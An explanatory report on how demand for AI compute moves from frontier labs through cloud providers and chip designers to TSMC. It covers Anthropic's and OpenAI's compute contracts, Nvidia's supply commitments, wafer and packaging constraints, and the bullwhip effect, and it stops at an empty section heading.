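# How demand for AI compute reaches the chip foundry, and how the chips can come too late

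## The companies between an AI lab and a chip factory

Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, need enormous amounts of computing power, or "compute", but don't manufacture the machines that supply it. Their compute comes from accelerators, which are chips built for AI calculations. The best-known kind is Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). A lab usually rents accelerators from a cloud company, which buys them from a chip designer. The designer pays a foundry to make them. A foundry is a manufacturer that makes chips to other companies' designs and sells none of its own. For accelerators, the foundry is almost always Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC).

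Orders travel up this chain from the lab to the factory, and chips travel back down. A lab's need for compute can change within months, but a chip factory takes years to build and equip, so someone has to commit money long before the demand is certain. Can a lab's need for compute in a given year reach the factory early enough to be met, and who loses if it cannot? In October 2026, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, C.C. Wei, described demand as "still far above our capability today to supply", according to ABC News' *Taiwan chipmaker TSMC explores Texas investment to expand production in the US* (2026).

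### What each company sells, and what it commits to early

The table sets out the links in order. The time horizons are rough, and they differ from one deal to the next.

| Link | Examples | What it sells | What it commits to early | How far ahead it decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Use of its AI models | Long contracts for compute | One to several years |
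| Hyperscaler | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Oracle | Mostly rented compute | Land, buildings, power, accelerators | One to three years |
| Chip designer | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom | Accelerators, sometimes whole racks of them | Design work, factory output, memory, packaging | A year or more for supplies, several years for a new design |
| Foundry | TSMC, Samsung, SMIC | Chip manufacturing | Factories and the tools inside them | Two years or more for a factory, over five for a new technology |
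| Suppliers of memory, parts and tools | SK hynix, ASML | Memory chips, packaging materials, factory machines | Their own factories and components | Often years |

A hyperscaler is a company that runs cloud data centers at the largest scale. It has to secure a site, a building and a power connection before the first accelerator arrives, and so before any lab pays rent on it. Smaller AI clouds such as CoreWeave and Nebius are in the same business and now make up a significant part of it. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's November 2026 filing, splits Nvidia's quarterly data-center revenue into $60.1 billion (about 56%) from hyperscale customers and $47.5 billion from AI clouds, industry and other enterprises.

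Nvidia owns no chip factory. It sells finished products built to its designs, and it has to reserve factory output, memory and packaging before its own customers pay. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter, according to the same summary. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) put its total commitments to suppliers and customers together at $540 billion. Nvidia's gross margin that quarter was about 75%, so the products it sold cost it roughly $29 billion. At that rate, $390 billion would cover more than 13 quarters of costs, or about ten and a half at the higher costs that Nvidia's own forecast for the following quarter implies. Nvidia's sales are growing fast, so it may use up the supplies sooner than this suggests, but if demand fell, it would owe a great deal of money for things it could not sell.

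The foundry has to commit money furthest ahead of demand. TSMC's 2026 budget for capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as factories and tools) is $60 billion to $64 billion. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), finance chief Wendell Huang said 70% to 80% of it would go to the most advanced manufacturing technologies, and 10% to 20% to packaging, testing and related work. Wei added that it takes more than five years to develop a technology and its products, prepare the capacity and reach high-volume production. A technology that reaches high volume in 2028 would therefore have begun development in 2023 or earlier.

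More suppliers sit behind the foundry, each with its own lead time (the gap between a commitment and the delivery that depends on it). ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. SK hynix, a South Korean memory maker, supplies the fast memory that sits beside the processor, and NVIDIA announced a multiyear technology partnership with it in August 2026. *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (Wang, 2026) reported Wei's remark that TSMC was short of equipment for making advanced chips, and that the equipment makers attributed this to shortages of components from their own suppliers.

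Underestimating demand for chips hurts different companies than overestimating it. If too few chips arrive, the lab trains its next model later or turns customers away, and the cloud company may own a powered building with no chips to put in it. If the foundry builds too much capacity, the lab may be fine, but the designer owes money for supplies it cannot use and the foundry has an idle factory. The foundry therefore has a reason to wait for firmer evidence of demand before it builds, while the lab has a reason to want it to build sooner.

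### From wafer to working cluster

"A chip" at one end of the chain is a different object from "compute" at the other, so it helps to follow one physical accelerator between them. One example is Rubin, the Nvidia GPU that began shipping in volume in 2026.

Nvidia's engineers send the finished design to TSMC, which turns it into a set of masks, the plates that carry the pattern for each layer of the chip. TSMC makes the chips on wafers, which are discs of very pure silicon 300 millimeters across. Machines in the factory, or "fab", add thin layers of material, print patterns on them with light and etch away the unwanted material. They repeat this through many hundreds of steps, which take some months. Foundries measure their capacity in wafers per month because wafers, rather than individual chips, move through the factory.

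A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing technology. TSMC's nodes have names like N5, N3 and N2, for 5, 3 and 2 nanometers, though the numbers no longer correspond to any single measurement on the chip. A newer node packs more transistors into the same area. A design made for N3 can't be manufactured on an N5 production line without changes, so a designer who books the wrong node can't fix the mistake just by changing the order.

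AI processors are unusually large, so they use up wafers quickly. A standard lithography machine can print an area of at most 26 by 33 millimeters, or 858 square millimeters, in one exposure, a maximum known as the reticle limit. A wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimeters, enough for 82 pieces of that size, called dies, if no silicon were wasted. But rectangular dies don't fit neatly on a round wafer, so only about 60 fit, and some of those will have defects. Rubin uses two dies of nearly this size in each GPU, so even a wafer with no defects yields only about 30 GPUs.

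After testing and sawing, the dies still cannot do useful AI work without memory that delivers data faster than ordinary memory can. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) does this by stacking memory chips and placing the stacks right beside the processor. A base die at the bottom of each stack handles the connections, and some of these base dies also come from foundries. 蘇 (2026), in *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*, a report on figures from the Taipei research firm TrendForce, noted that new orders for HBM base dies were adding to the revenue of Samsung's foundry business. HBM therefore also competes for some foundry capacity.

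Advanced packaging joins the processor dies and the HBM stacks into one unit. TSMC's main method for accelerators is CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate". The dies and the memory sit side by side on a thin layer with very fine wiring. That layer sits on a larger base, the substrate, which connects to the circuit board. According to *台积电法说会*, 张's Chinese text of TSMC's October 2026 earnings call, Wei described volume production of packages at five times the reticle limit, which is about 4,300 square millimeters, or a square some 65 millimeters on a side. TSMC is developing versions at nine and 14 times the limit. Packaging needs its own production lines, so capacity can run short even when wafers are plentiful. Wei told analysts in July that TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that it was limiting customers' growth.

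The packaged accelerator then goes to companies that build servers. Wei named three Taiwanese ones, Hon Hai, Asustek and Wistron, among the firms behind the island's AI industry, Wang reported. Server builders mount the accelerators on boards with ordinary processors (CPUs), networking chips and cooling, and fit the boards into a rack, a metal cabinet about as tall as a person. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 is a rack with 72 GPUs wired closely enough to work like a single machine for many purposes. By November 2026 it was shipping at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft's Azure, Oracle's cloud and Nebius, according to secwatch.observer.

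After a rack is delivered, the cloud company still has to connect it to power, cooling and a fast network, and link it with many other racks into a cluster, a group of machines that can work on one job. A lab can train or run a model on the rack only after this is done. A shortage at any of these steps can hold up everything the earlier steps produced, so a forecast of chip output for a given year is at best an upper limit on the new compute those chips will provide that year.

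### Where the chain branches

In the simplest route, described above, a lab rents Nvidia hardware from a cloud company. Several large buyers skip or combine steps in the supply chain.

Google owns a frontier lab, runs a hyperscale cloud and designs an accelerator, the tensor processing unit (TPU), with help from Broadcom and others. Amazon designs accelerators called Trainium. These are custom chips, which one hyperscaler or lab specifies mainly for its own data centers and sometimes rents to others. Labs have started to design their own too. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it was designing accelerators with Broadcom. Nvidia is not involved in these chips, but Broadcom or a similar firm may act as a design partner that turns the buyer's plans into something a factory can make.

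Nvidia has moved down the supply chain towards the data center. It once sold mainly chips and cards, but now calls itself a "data center scale AI infrastructure company" in its annual report. Cloud companies increasingly order whole racks from it rather than individual chips.

These branches of the supply chain mostly lead to the same foundry, TSMC. A lab that moves from Nvidia GPUs to a custom chip gets a different designer and perhaps a better price, but it is probably still waiting for TSMC's wafers. Ordinary processors (CPUs) need those wafers too. Wei said in July that AI agents, models which carry out multi-step tasks with software tools, were reviving demand for CPUs in AI data centers, and that almost all the companies that design those CPUs are TSMC customers. All of these chips use the same kind of leading-edge technology, so more wafers for one kind can mean fewer for another,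 and TSMC works with its customers to balance the supply between CPUs, GPUs and "XPUs", a loose industry term for custom accelerators.

Information about demand can also bypass some of the companies that orders pass through. TSMC plans its capacity with its customers and with what Wei calls its "customers' customers", who are mainly the cloud companies. 张 reported that by October 2026 TSMC had also sent its own teams to check construction and power supply at US data centers. Because it can see whether a building has electricity, it has less need to rely on what chip designers tell it about demand. Labs that don't order their own chips are one link further away than the cloud companies, and TSMC learns of their demand largely through their cloud providers' plans.

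One customer may try to own the factory as well. Elon Musk plans a chipmaking complex in Texas called Terafab, and TSMC has discussed taking part, but the two sides disagree about who would run it. Wei insisted that TSMC must run any plant it takes part in, while Musk wrote that "we will build and run the fab" and that TSMC would at most sublease a portion, according to ABC News.

### How much depends on one foundry

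TSMC took a record 72.5% of the world foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). Samsung came second with 5.9% and China's SMIC third with 5.4% (Evertiq, *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record*, 2026), so TSMC is about 12 times the size of its nearest rival by revenue. Its overall share understates AI's dependence on TSMC because it includes older nodes, where there are many more manufacturers. ABC News puts TSMC's share of the most advanced chips at over 90%.

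TSMC, in turn, depends on demand for AI chips. High-performance computing, its category for AI accelerators and other processors for demanding work, brought in 68% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 66% the quarter before. Smartphones brought in 21%. AI's share is at most 68%, since the category also includes chips that have little to do with AI. A better sign of how far AI has filled the factories is TrendForce's finding, reported by 蘇, that AI server chips were keeping TSMC's 5/4-nanometer and 3-nanometer lines full in the second quarter. Those lines also earn TSMC the most. In the third quarter, the 3-nanometer node brought in 33% of its wafer revenue, the 5-nanometer node 28%, and the new 2-nanometer node 8%, according to 张's text of the call.

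Nvidia is even more exposed. In the quarter it reported in November 2026, data centers brought in $107.6 billion of its $115.8 billion in revenue, or 93%.

With so few companies at each link, one firm's misjudgment affects many others. If TSMC builds too little capacity, Nvidia, Google and Amazon all run short of chips in the same year, and so do the labs that rent from them. The chip designers can't quickly switch foundries. Wei, who has an obvious interest in discouraging customers from leaving, told analysts in July that learning a new manufacturer's technology, running test chips, preparing capacity and raising output takes about five years.

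## How a lab's compute plan becomes an order for wafers

A lab's need for compute starts as an internal forecast, then becomes a contract with a cloud company, a line in that company's budget, an order to a chip designer and finally the designer's booking at the foundry, TSMC. Each of these documents binds different companies for a different number of years. Much of the detail about the forecast and the contract became public in autumn 2026, when Anthropic filed an S-1, the registration statement US regulators require before a company sells stock to the public.

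### The lab's forecast

The lab has to estimate how much compute it will need to train new models, run experiments and serve users. The training estimate is mostly arithmetic. Suppose a training run needs 10^26 operations and has to finish in 90 days. If each accelerator can perform 2 × 10^15 operations per second and achieves 40% of that speed in practice, it contributes about 6 × 10^21 operations over the run, so the lab needs about 16,000 accelerators. The industry measures large amounts of compute by the electrical power the machines draw. At 2 kilowatts per accelerator, including cooling and networking, this run would need about 32 megawatts. The big compute deals are for gigawatts (1 gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts), so the final training run of a single model can be a small part of a lab's plan.

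The compute needed for experiments and for serving users is harder to forecast. Researchers can use almost any amount, and the amount needed to serve users depends on how many customers there are. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. Most of it went to research and development, and an estimated third or less went to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). A lab that runs short can postpone some experiments, but customers who can't get service may go to a competitor.

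A lab also has to decide how much growth to plan for. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). If the company's estimates are good, actual growth should exceed that scenario about nine times out of ten. Planning this way protects Anthropic from bills it can't pay, but the company should expect to run short of compute more often than not.

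This seems to be what happened in 2026. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17.0 billion, about 12 times the figure a year earlier. The company spent $5.0 billion that quarter on compute under short-term commitments, which it said cost "significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). This spending was equal to about half of its compute and infrastructure costs for the quarter, and was one of the main reasons that an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter became a loss of $567 million in the third.

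The forecast itself binds nobody. A chip designer or a foundry can't rely on it until the lab signs something.

### The cloud contract

The first binding document is usually the lab's contract with a cloud company. Its most important term is the minimum payment, which the lab owes whether or not it uses the capacity. The table shows Anthropic's largest disclosed arrangements, as described in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) and *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

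| Supplier | Amount | Period | When Anthropic can stop paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | If Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the problem |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | If Amazon seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the problem |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | As above for Microsoft, and for any block of capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered |
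| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after initial periods that end in January and March 2027 |
| Google and other providers of TPU capacity | An estimated $125 billion to $150 billion | Deliveries from 2028 to 2031 | Payments depend on delivery, price and certain deployment conditions |

Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon include a "true-up", which requires Anthropic to pay roughly the difference if it uses less than a minimum amount of their services. Google's minimum is $121.3 billion by July 2033, so if Anthropic had used only $100 billion by then, it would owe Google roughly $21.3 billion, subject to some adjustments. The minimums change as the companies renegotiate. Google's was $114.5 billion in the version of the S-1 that Anthropic filed on October 26, and rose to the current figure a week later.

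Anthropic's agreements with SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX, have a headline figure of $120.5 billion, but either company can end them early. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity, expected in December 2026. If Anthropic gave notice as soon as the initial periods ended, it would be out of both agreements by about June 2027, having paid roughly $15 billion to $22 billion from December on. SpaceXAI can leave on the same terms, so Anthropic can't be sure of having this capacity in 2028.

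A contract may also contain options, which give the lab the right to buy more capacity without obliging it to. An option keeps the lab's place in the queue at low cost, but it gives the cloud company much less reason to order chips than a firm commitment does, since the lab may never use it.

By November 10, Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations came to $900.9 billion, most of it for computing, EconoTimes reported. Only $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026. Anthropic expects to incur a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. The commitments therefore average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 through December 2030, compared with revenue of $17.0 billion a quarter in late 2026, or $68 billion a year. Zinner pointed out that we can't add up the individual deals to find how much Anthropic must pay regardless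 of usage, because some have minimums, others allow cancellation and still others depend on future deliveries.

Cloud companies report their backlog, the total value of signed contracts for services they haven't yet delivered ("remaining performance obligations" in accounting language). Amazon's cloud business had a backlog of roughly $578 billion at the end of September 2026, and Sean calculated that Anthropic's minimum alone made up about 19% of it. At the end of 2025, OpenAI accounted for about 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion commercial backlog.

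A backlog is better evidence of demand than a forecast because a customer has signed for it. But it becomes revenue only when the cloud company delivers the capacity, and only to the extent that the customer can pay. The long commitments start with the lab, whose own customers have made no similar promise to it. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) notes that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time.

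### The hyperscaler's budget

The cloud company budgets capital spending for buildings, power and accelerators, and it usually gives investors a forecast of the total.

In their first results of 2026, Amazon forecast capex of about $200 billion for the year, Google's parent company Alphabet $175 billion to $185 billion, and Meta $115 billion to $135 billion. Oracle had planned about $50 billion for its fiscal year ending in May. Microsoft's capex was below $50 billion in the quarter it reported in October 2026, or close to $200 billion a year. These periods don't match exactly, but together the five companies were planning to spend more than $700 billion a year, over 11 times TSMC's capex budget for 2026.

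The two numbers aren't directly comparable, since much of the hyperscalers' money goes to things TSMC isn't involved in, and TSMC can use a factory for far longer than a cloud company can use an accelerator. Still, a hyperscaler can change its budget much faster than TSMC can change its output. Alphabet began 2025 with a capex forecast of $75 billion and had raised it to $91–93 billion by October. If TSMC had started building a factory in response, it could not have produced chips there that year.

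A company can lower its capex forecast as easily as raise it, but the agreements it signs under that budget are binding. Sean noted, for instance, that Amazon had signed $165 billion of leases that hadn't yet started. If a lab withdraws, the cloud company keeps whatever minimum payment it can collect and can rent the machines to someone else, but it still has to pay for the buildings and chips it has ordered.

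Capex can also be a misleading measure of demand. According to Sean, Microsoft told investors in October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was arriving later than planned. Microsoft counts certain long leases as capex, so late deliveries under those leases can lower its reported spending even when it wants as many chips as before.

### The order for accelerators

The hyperscaler then sends purchase orders to a chip designer. Neither side usually publishes the quantities, prices or cancellation terms. The best public evidence comes from the designer's commitments to its own suppliers.

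Nvidia's supply commitments have grown very quickly. In May 2026, its inventory, prepayments and purchase commitments totaled almost $145 billion, according to Financial News' *Nvidia's Supply Chain Investment Just Crossed $145 Billion* (2026). Its supply commitments alone were $279 billion in August and $390 billion in November, so the comparison with May, if anything, understates the growth.

Most of the $279 billion isn't for TSMC. 정 (2026), in *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달*, a Korean report on the August figure, attributed it mainly to long-term contracts with the memory makers Samsung, SK hynix and Micron. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* put the memory portion at $160 billion, or about 57%. That left at most $119 billion for wafers, packaging, circuit boards, assembly and everything else, so the total is more than twice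 what Nvidia had committed to wafers.

Nvidia has also been paying to expand smaller parts of the supply chain. It committed billions of dollars to six suppliers of substrates, packaging, chip testing and optical parts, and expects the extra supply from 2027 through 2028, according to Uko's *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (2026). In November it added agreements with Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics for more substrates, and said it was working with the packaging companies Amkor and SPIL to expand capacity outside TSMC (NVIDIA, 2026).

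These agreements can be purchase commitments or prepayments. With a purchase commitment, the designer promises to buy a quantity later and pays on delivery, but owes money if it cancels. With a prepayment, the designer pays in advance and recovers the money through later deliveries, and the supplier can spend the money on new equipment. A prepayment is the stronger signal because the supplier already holds the money if the designer changes its mind. Nvidia has long warned in its annual reports that it may place orders it can't cancel and pay deposits to secure capacity, because some of its products take more than a year to make.

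Nvidia has also committed money to its customers. Shilov reported that its commitments to suppliers and customers total $540 billion, which implies about $150 billion for customers. If some of this money helps customers buy accelerators, their orders partly result from Nvidia's own spending and are weaker evidence of independent demand.

Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts in March 2026 that the company had secured the supply chain it needed for more than $100 billion of AI chip revenue in 2027. He did not say how much Broadcom had promised its suppliers in return.

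### The booking at TSMC

The designer's last step is to book wafers and packaging. It typically gives the foundry a forecast that covers a year or more and updates it regularly. Closer to production, it confirms the quantities with purchase orders, which oblige it to pay. TSMC uses the forecasts to plan, but judges for itself how far to trust them before it builds anything.

Chip designers sometimes pay to reserve capacity at a foundry. TSMC's accounts have included such payments as "temporary receipts from customers". TSMC doesn't break them down by customer.

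Outsiders know least about the contracts for foundry capacity, which was the scarcest capacity in 2026. NVIDIA said its Vera Rubin systems use TSMC's 5-nanometer and 3-nanometer nodes and CoWoS packaging, but it didn't give a number of wafers. Outsiders can't see how many wafers a designer has booked for a given quarter, what it would pay to cancel, or how much of the booking another customer could take over.

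### Following one order: Anthropic's TPUs

Anthropic's use of Google's TPUs involves each of these handovers, and parts of it are unusually well documented. Google designs the chip with Broadcom's help, and TSMC manufactures it.

In October 2025, Anthropic and Google announced that Anthropic would use up to one million TPUs, with well over a gigawatt of capacity coming online in 2026. Two months later, Tan revealed that Anthropic had also ordered $10 billion of racks from Broadcom, followed by another $11 billion order for delivery in late 2026. The racks in the first order were built around Ironwood, then Google's newest TPU. Anthropic was thus both renting TPUs from Google's cloud and ordering whole racks of them through Broadcom.

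The next order was larger. On April 6, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement with Google and Broadcom for "multiple gigawatts" of TPU capacity, starting in 2027. Broadcom said in a securities filing that it would supply about 3.5 gigawatts, on top of the 1 gigawatt already arriving in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity*. Both companies are describing the same gigawatts, so a total of the industry's plans should count them only once. In a separate agreement, Broadcom committed to design and supply future generations of TPUs for Google through 2031.

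Particle.news' *Broadcom Seals 2031 Google TPU Deal as Anthropic Secures 3.5GW From 2027* reported that Anthropic's use of the 3.5 gigawatts depended on its continued commercial performance. In April 2026 the order was firmer than a plan, but it could still be dropped if Anthropic's business weakened.

*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes Anthropic Direct, a program under which Anthropic has begun to set up its own data centers. Partner companies secure the sites and power and run the buildings, and Anthropic leases the compute. Its rent over five-year leases comes to $125.2 billion, excluding interest.

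Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, studied how Anthropic financed an earlier part of this buildout. In November 2025 Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in US computing infrastructure, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI identified roughly $35 billion of debt to buy more than 1 gigawatt of TPU systems for Anthropic to lease, with separate financing for five data centers from the company Fluidstack. Broadcom agreed to support much of the TPU debt, under certain conditions, if Anthropic stopped paying.

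Broadcom also offers Anthropic credit. Under an agreement dated March 31, 2026, Anthropic can pay Broadcom's quarterly fees on leased equipment with up to $42 billion in notes instead of cash. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which is added to the debt every quarter, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). At that rate, $1 billion of notes left unpaid for five years would grow to about $1.56 billion. The rate rises to 13% for notes issued during what the agreement calls a "Breach Period".

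Under this arrangement, Broadcom can still lose money after it delivers the racks if Anthropic withdraws, through its support for the lenders and any notes it has accepted. In a simple sale, the buyer would bear the risk that nobody uses the chips. Broadcom therefore has more reason than an ordinary supplier to check that Anthropic will need the chips before it books the wafers.

The public record has gaps even before the orders reach TSMC. In the contracts it filed, Anthropic blacked out the prices per "pod" (a large group of connected TPUs) and the revenue targets attached to some of Google's financing. According to capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*, Broadcom named Anthropic when describing the computing capacity in its April filing, but wrote only of "a customer" when describing the financing in June. The dollar amounts in the S-1 also don't correspond directly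 to the gigawatts in the announcements. For example, Google's minimum of $121.3 billion covers a hosting agreement that started in April 2026, and nothing public shows how much of it will pay for the 3.5 gigawatts.

Broadcom's order to TSMC isn't public, but it can be roughly estimated. The October 2025 announcement implies a little over 1 kilowatt per TPU, including cooling and networking. Newer chips tend to draw more, so a reasonable range is 1 to 2 kilowatts. At that rate, 3.5 gigawatts would power 1.75 million to 3.5 million TPUs. If each TPU used two dies about as large as those in Nvidia's Rubin, a wafer would hold enough dies for about 30 TPUs, before defects. Anthropic's order would then need about 58,000 to 117,000 wafers, or about 5,000 to 10,000 a month if TSMC made them all within a year. The true figure could fall outside this range because it depends heavily on the new chips'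 size and power use.

### OpenAI's announced deals

OpenAI's plans became public through a series of very large deals that it announced in the second half of 2025. The deals differed considerably in their legal standing.

| Partner | Announced | Size when announced | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | July 2025 | 4.5 gigawatts, reportedly $300 billion over about five years | Cloud contract |
| Nvidia | September 2025 | At least 10 gigawatts | Letter of intent |
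| AMD | October 2025 | 6 gigawatts, the first from late 2026 | Agreement delivered in stages |
| Broadcom | October 2025 | 10 gigawatts of custom accelerators by the end of 2029 | Term sheet for the racks |
| Microsoft | October 2025 | $250 billion of cloud services | Cloud contract |
| Amazon | November 2025 | $38 billion over seven years | Cloud contract |

The three cloud contracts resemble Anthropic's and total about $588 billion. A letter of intent is much weaker than a contract, because it records what two companies hope to agree on and usually doesn't oblige either to buy or sell anything. A term sheet goes a little further by listing the main terms of a contract the companies still have to write.

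The AMD deal is an example of staging. The first stage was 1 gigawatt of AMD's MI450 accelerators, with the remaining 5 gigawatts to follow over several years. AMD also gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares at a nominal price, in portions that depend partly on how many gigawatts OpenAI buys. This gives OpenAI a strong incentive, but not an obligation, to complete the later stages. TSMC could reasonably count on the first gigawatt much more than the sixth when planning its factories.

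The Nvidia letter shows how much can change between an announcement and a contract. In September 2025, Nvidia said it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI deployed its 10 gigawatts. In a filing that November, it warned investors that a final agreement was not assured. It invested $30 billion in February 2026.

OpenAI's total spending plans also changed. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. By February 2026 the company was reportedly telling investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030. The second figure covers a shorter period, so OpenAI hadn't necessarily cut its plans by more than half. But a supplier that had spread the $1.4 trillion evenly over the eight years would have expected roughly $875 billion by the end of 2030.

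Apart from Oracle's, the firmest of these deals were announced in dollars, while the looser ones were announced mainly in gigawatts. The Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom announcements total 26 gigawatts. TSMC has firm orders only for the portion that those designers have turned into purchase orders, and none of them has published that figure.

### How long the commitments last

A new factory has to earn back its cost over many years. TSMC generally writes off its production machines over about five years and its buildings over up to 20. A factory can stay useful long after its machines are written off. TSMC still makes chips with the 28-nanometer technology it introduced in 2011.

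Anthropic's contracts may not support such an investment for as long as they last, because a cloud customer pays every month for the use of chips that TSMC makes only once. Anthropic's minimum payments to Google run until 2033, its contract with Amazon until 2036, and its total obligations until 2045. To serve a seven-year contract, Google may need most of the chips in the first few years, and TSMC would then get no more orders from that contract until the chips needed replacing. The obligations that extend into the 2040s are probably for buildings and power, since the disclosed leases on computing equipment last five years.

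TSMC isn't a party to any of these contracts. If a lab breaks its promise, the cloud company has a claim against the lab, but TSMC has a claim only against the chip designers that ordered from it, and only for what they ordered.

Suppose TSMC approved a factory at the end of 2026 and started production there in early 2029. At that point, Broadcom's agreement to supply Google with TPUs would have about three years left, and Anthropic would owe Google minimum payments for about another four and a half years. TSMC would still be depreciating the machines in 2034. The additional substrates, packaging and testing that Nvidia has reserved cover only 2027 and 2028, so those reservations would end before production began.

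## Why orders can misstate demand

A factory that TSMC approves at the end of 2026 will mostly make chips that nobody has ordered yet. TSMC therefore has to judge future demand partly from the orders and forecasts it receives now. These can be much larger or smaller than what customers end up using, even when every customer acts sensibly.

### The bullwhip effect

Companies' orders tend to swing more than their sales do, and the swings grow as orders pass up a supply chain, away from the final buyer. Researchers call this the bullwhip effect. Procter & Gamble noticed it in orders for its diapers. Babies used diapers at a steady rate, but distributors' orders varied a lot, and the company's own orders to its suppliers varied even more.

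Earlier researchers had attributed the effect to managers' mistakes. In *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (1997), Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang showed mathematically that rational companies produce it too. They started with an idealized buyer that orders exactly as much as it has just sold. This buyer doesn't forecast from past sales, can always get the goods after a fixed delay, pays nothing to place an order and faces a constant price. Dropping any one of these four assumptions makes orders vary more than sales.

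Consider forecasting. When sales rise, a buyer reasonably expects some of the increase to last, so it orders enough to replace what it sold and to cover higher sales during the wait for delivery. In the model, a fraction ρ of any change in demand carries over into the next period. With a lead time of L periods, the best order is:

order = latest demand + [ρ(1 − ρ^(L+1)) / (1 − ρ)] × latest change in demand

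Suppose ρ is 0.8 and demand rises from 100 to 110. With no lead time, the buyer orders 118. With a lead time of four periods it orders 137, and with eight it orders 145. At four periods, the variance of orders is about five times the variance of sales. If the next company up the chain treats 137 as the new level of demand and forecasts from it in the same way, it will order even more. The model assumes that buyers can return surplus goods for free, which is unusual for chips, so its results are more reliable for the direction of the error than for its size.

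Buyers also place orders in batches. Lee and colleagues noted that some manufacturers receive more than 70% of a month's orders in its last week. AI compute deals are much larger batches, since a lab may sign for several gigawatts at once and then sign nothing for months.

Price changes have a similar effect, because buyers stock up when a price is low or about to rise and then stop ordering for a while. TSMC limits this by keeping its prices fairly stable. Wei said in July 2026 that customers could not survive a sudden fourfold or fivefold increase, according to TSMC's transcript. But if TSMC doesn't raise prices enough to bring demand down to supply, it has to ration its wafers.

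### Ordering more than one needs

Rationing gives buyers a reason to order more than they need. Suppose two buyers each need 100 units, but the supplier has only 100 in total and divides them in proportion to the buyers' orders.

| Buyer A orders | Buyer B orders | A receives | B receives | Demand the supplier sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 200 |
| 200 | 100 | 67 | 33 | 300 |
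| 200 | 200 | 50 | 50 | 400 |

Buyer A gains 17 units by doubling its order, and buyer B can win them back only by doubling its own. Both then receive what they would have received by ordering only what they needed, but the supplier sees orders for 400 units when the buyers need 200. If it expands to make 400, the buyers won't need half of its output.

In Lee and colleagues' model, buyers don't know how much the supplier will produce, so they risk receiving everything they ordered. If a shortage were certain and surplus orders cost nothing, each buyer would instead always gain by ordering more.

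In a simplified version, a missing unit costs a buyer twice as much as a surplus one. The supplier has only 100 units with probability q and can otherwise fill every order. If both buyers order z units, ordering one more brings a buyer about 25/z extra units in a shortage and one surplus unit otherwise. The expected gain and loss balance when z = 50q/(1 − q), as long as this is at least 100.

If the two buyers think the chance of a shortage is 90%, each orders 450 units, for a total of 900. At 80%, each orders 200. At two-thirds or below, each orders the 100 it needs. The supplier could therefore see orders fall from 900 units to 200 just because the buyers became less worried about a shortage.

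Something like this has happened several times. *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* (1997), which the same researchers wrote as a version for managers, describes buyers of computer memory in the 1980s who placed duplicate orders with several suppliers, bought from the first that could deliver, and canceled the rest. When Hewlett-Packard rationed its LaserJet III printer, orders surged, and many resellers canceled once the rationing ended. The company lost millions of dollars on surplus stock and unnecessary capacity.

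AI chip buyers have less freedom to inflate their orders. A designer that has prepaid, or has promised to buy, loses money on units it doesn't need. TSMC also doesn't have to share its wafers in proportion to orders, and it checks customers' claims against other evidence. Buyers are therefore more likely to inflate forecasts than purchase orders. But TSMC has to start building a factory before it has purchase orders for most of the factory's output, so it depends on forecasts when they are least reliable.

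### Counting the same workload twice

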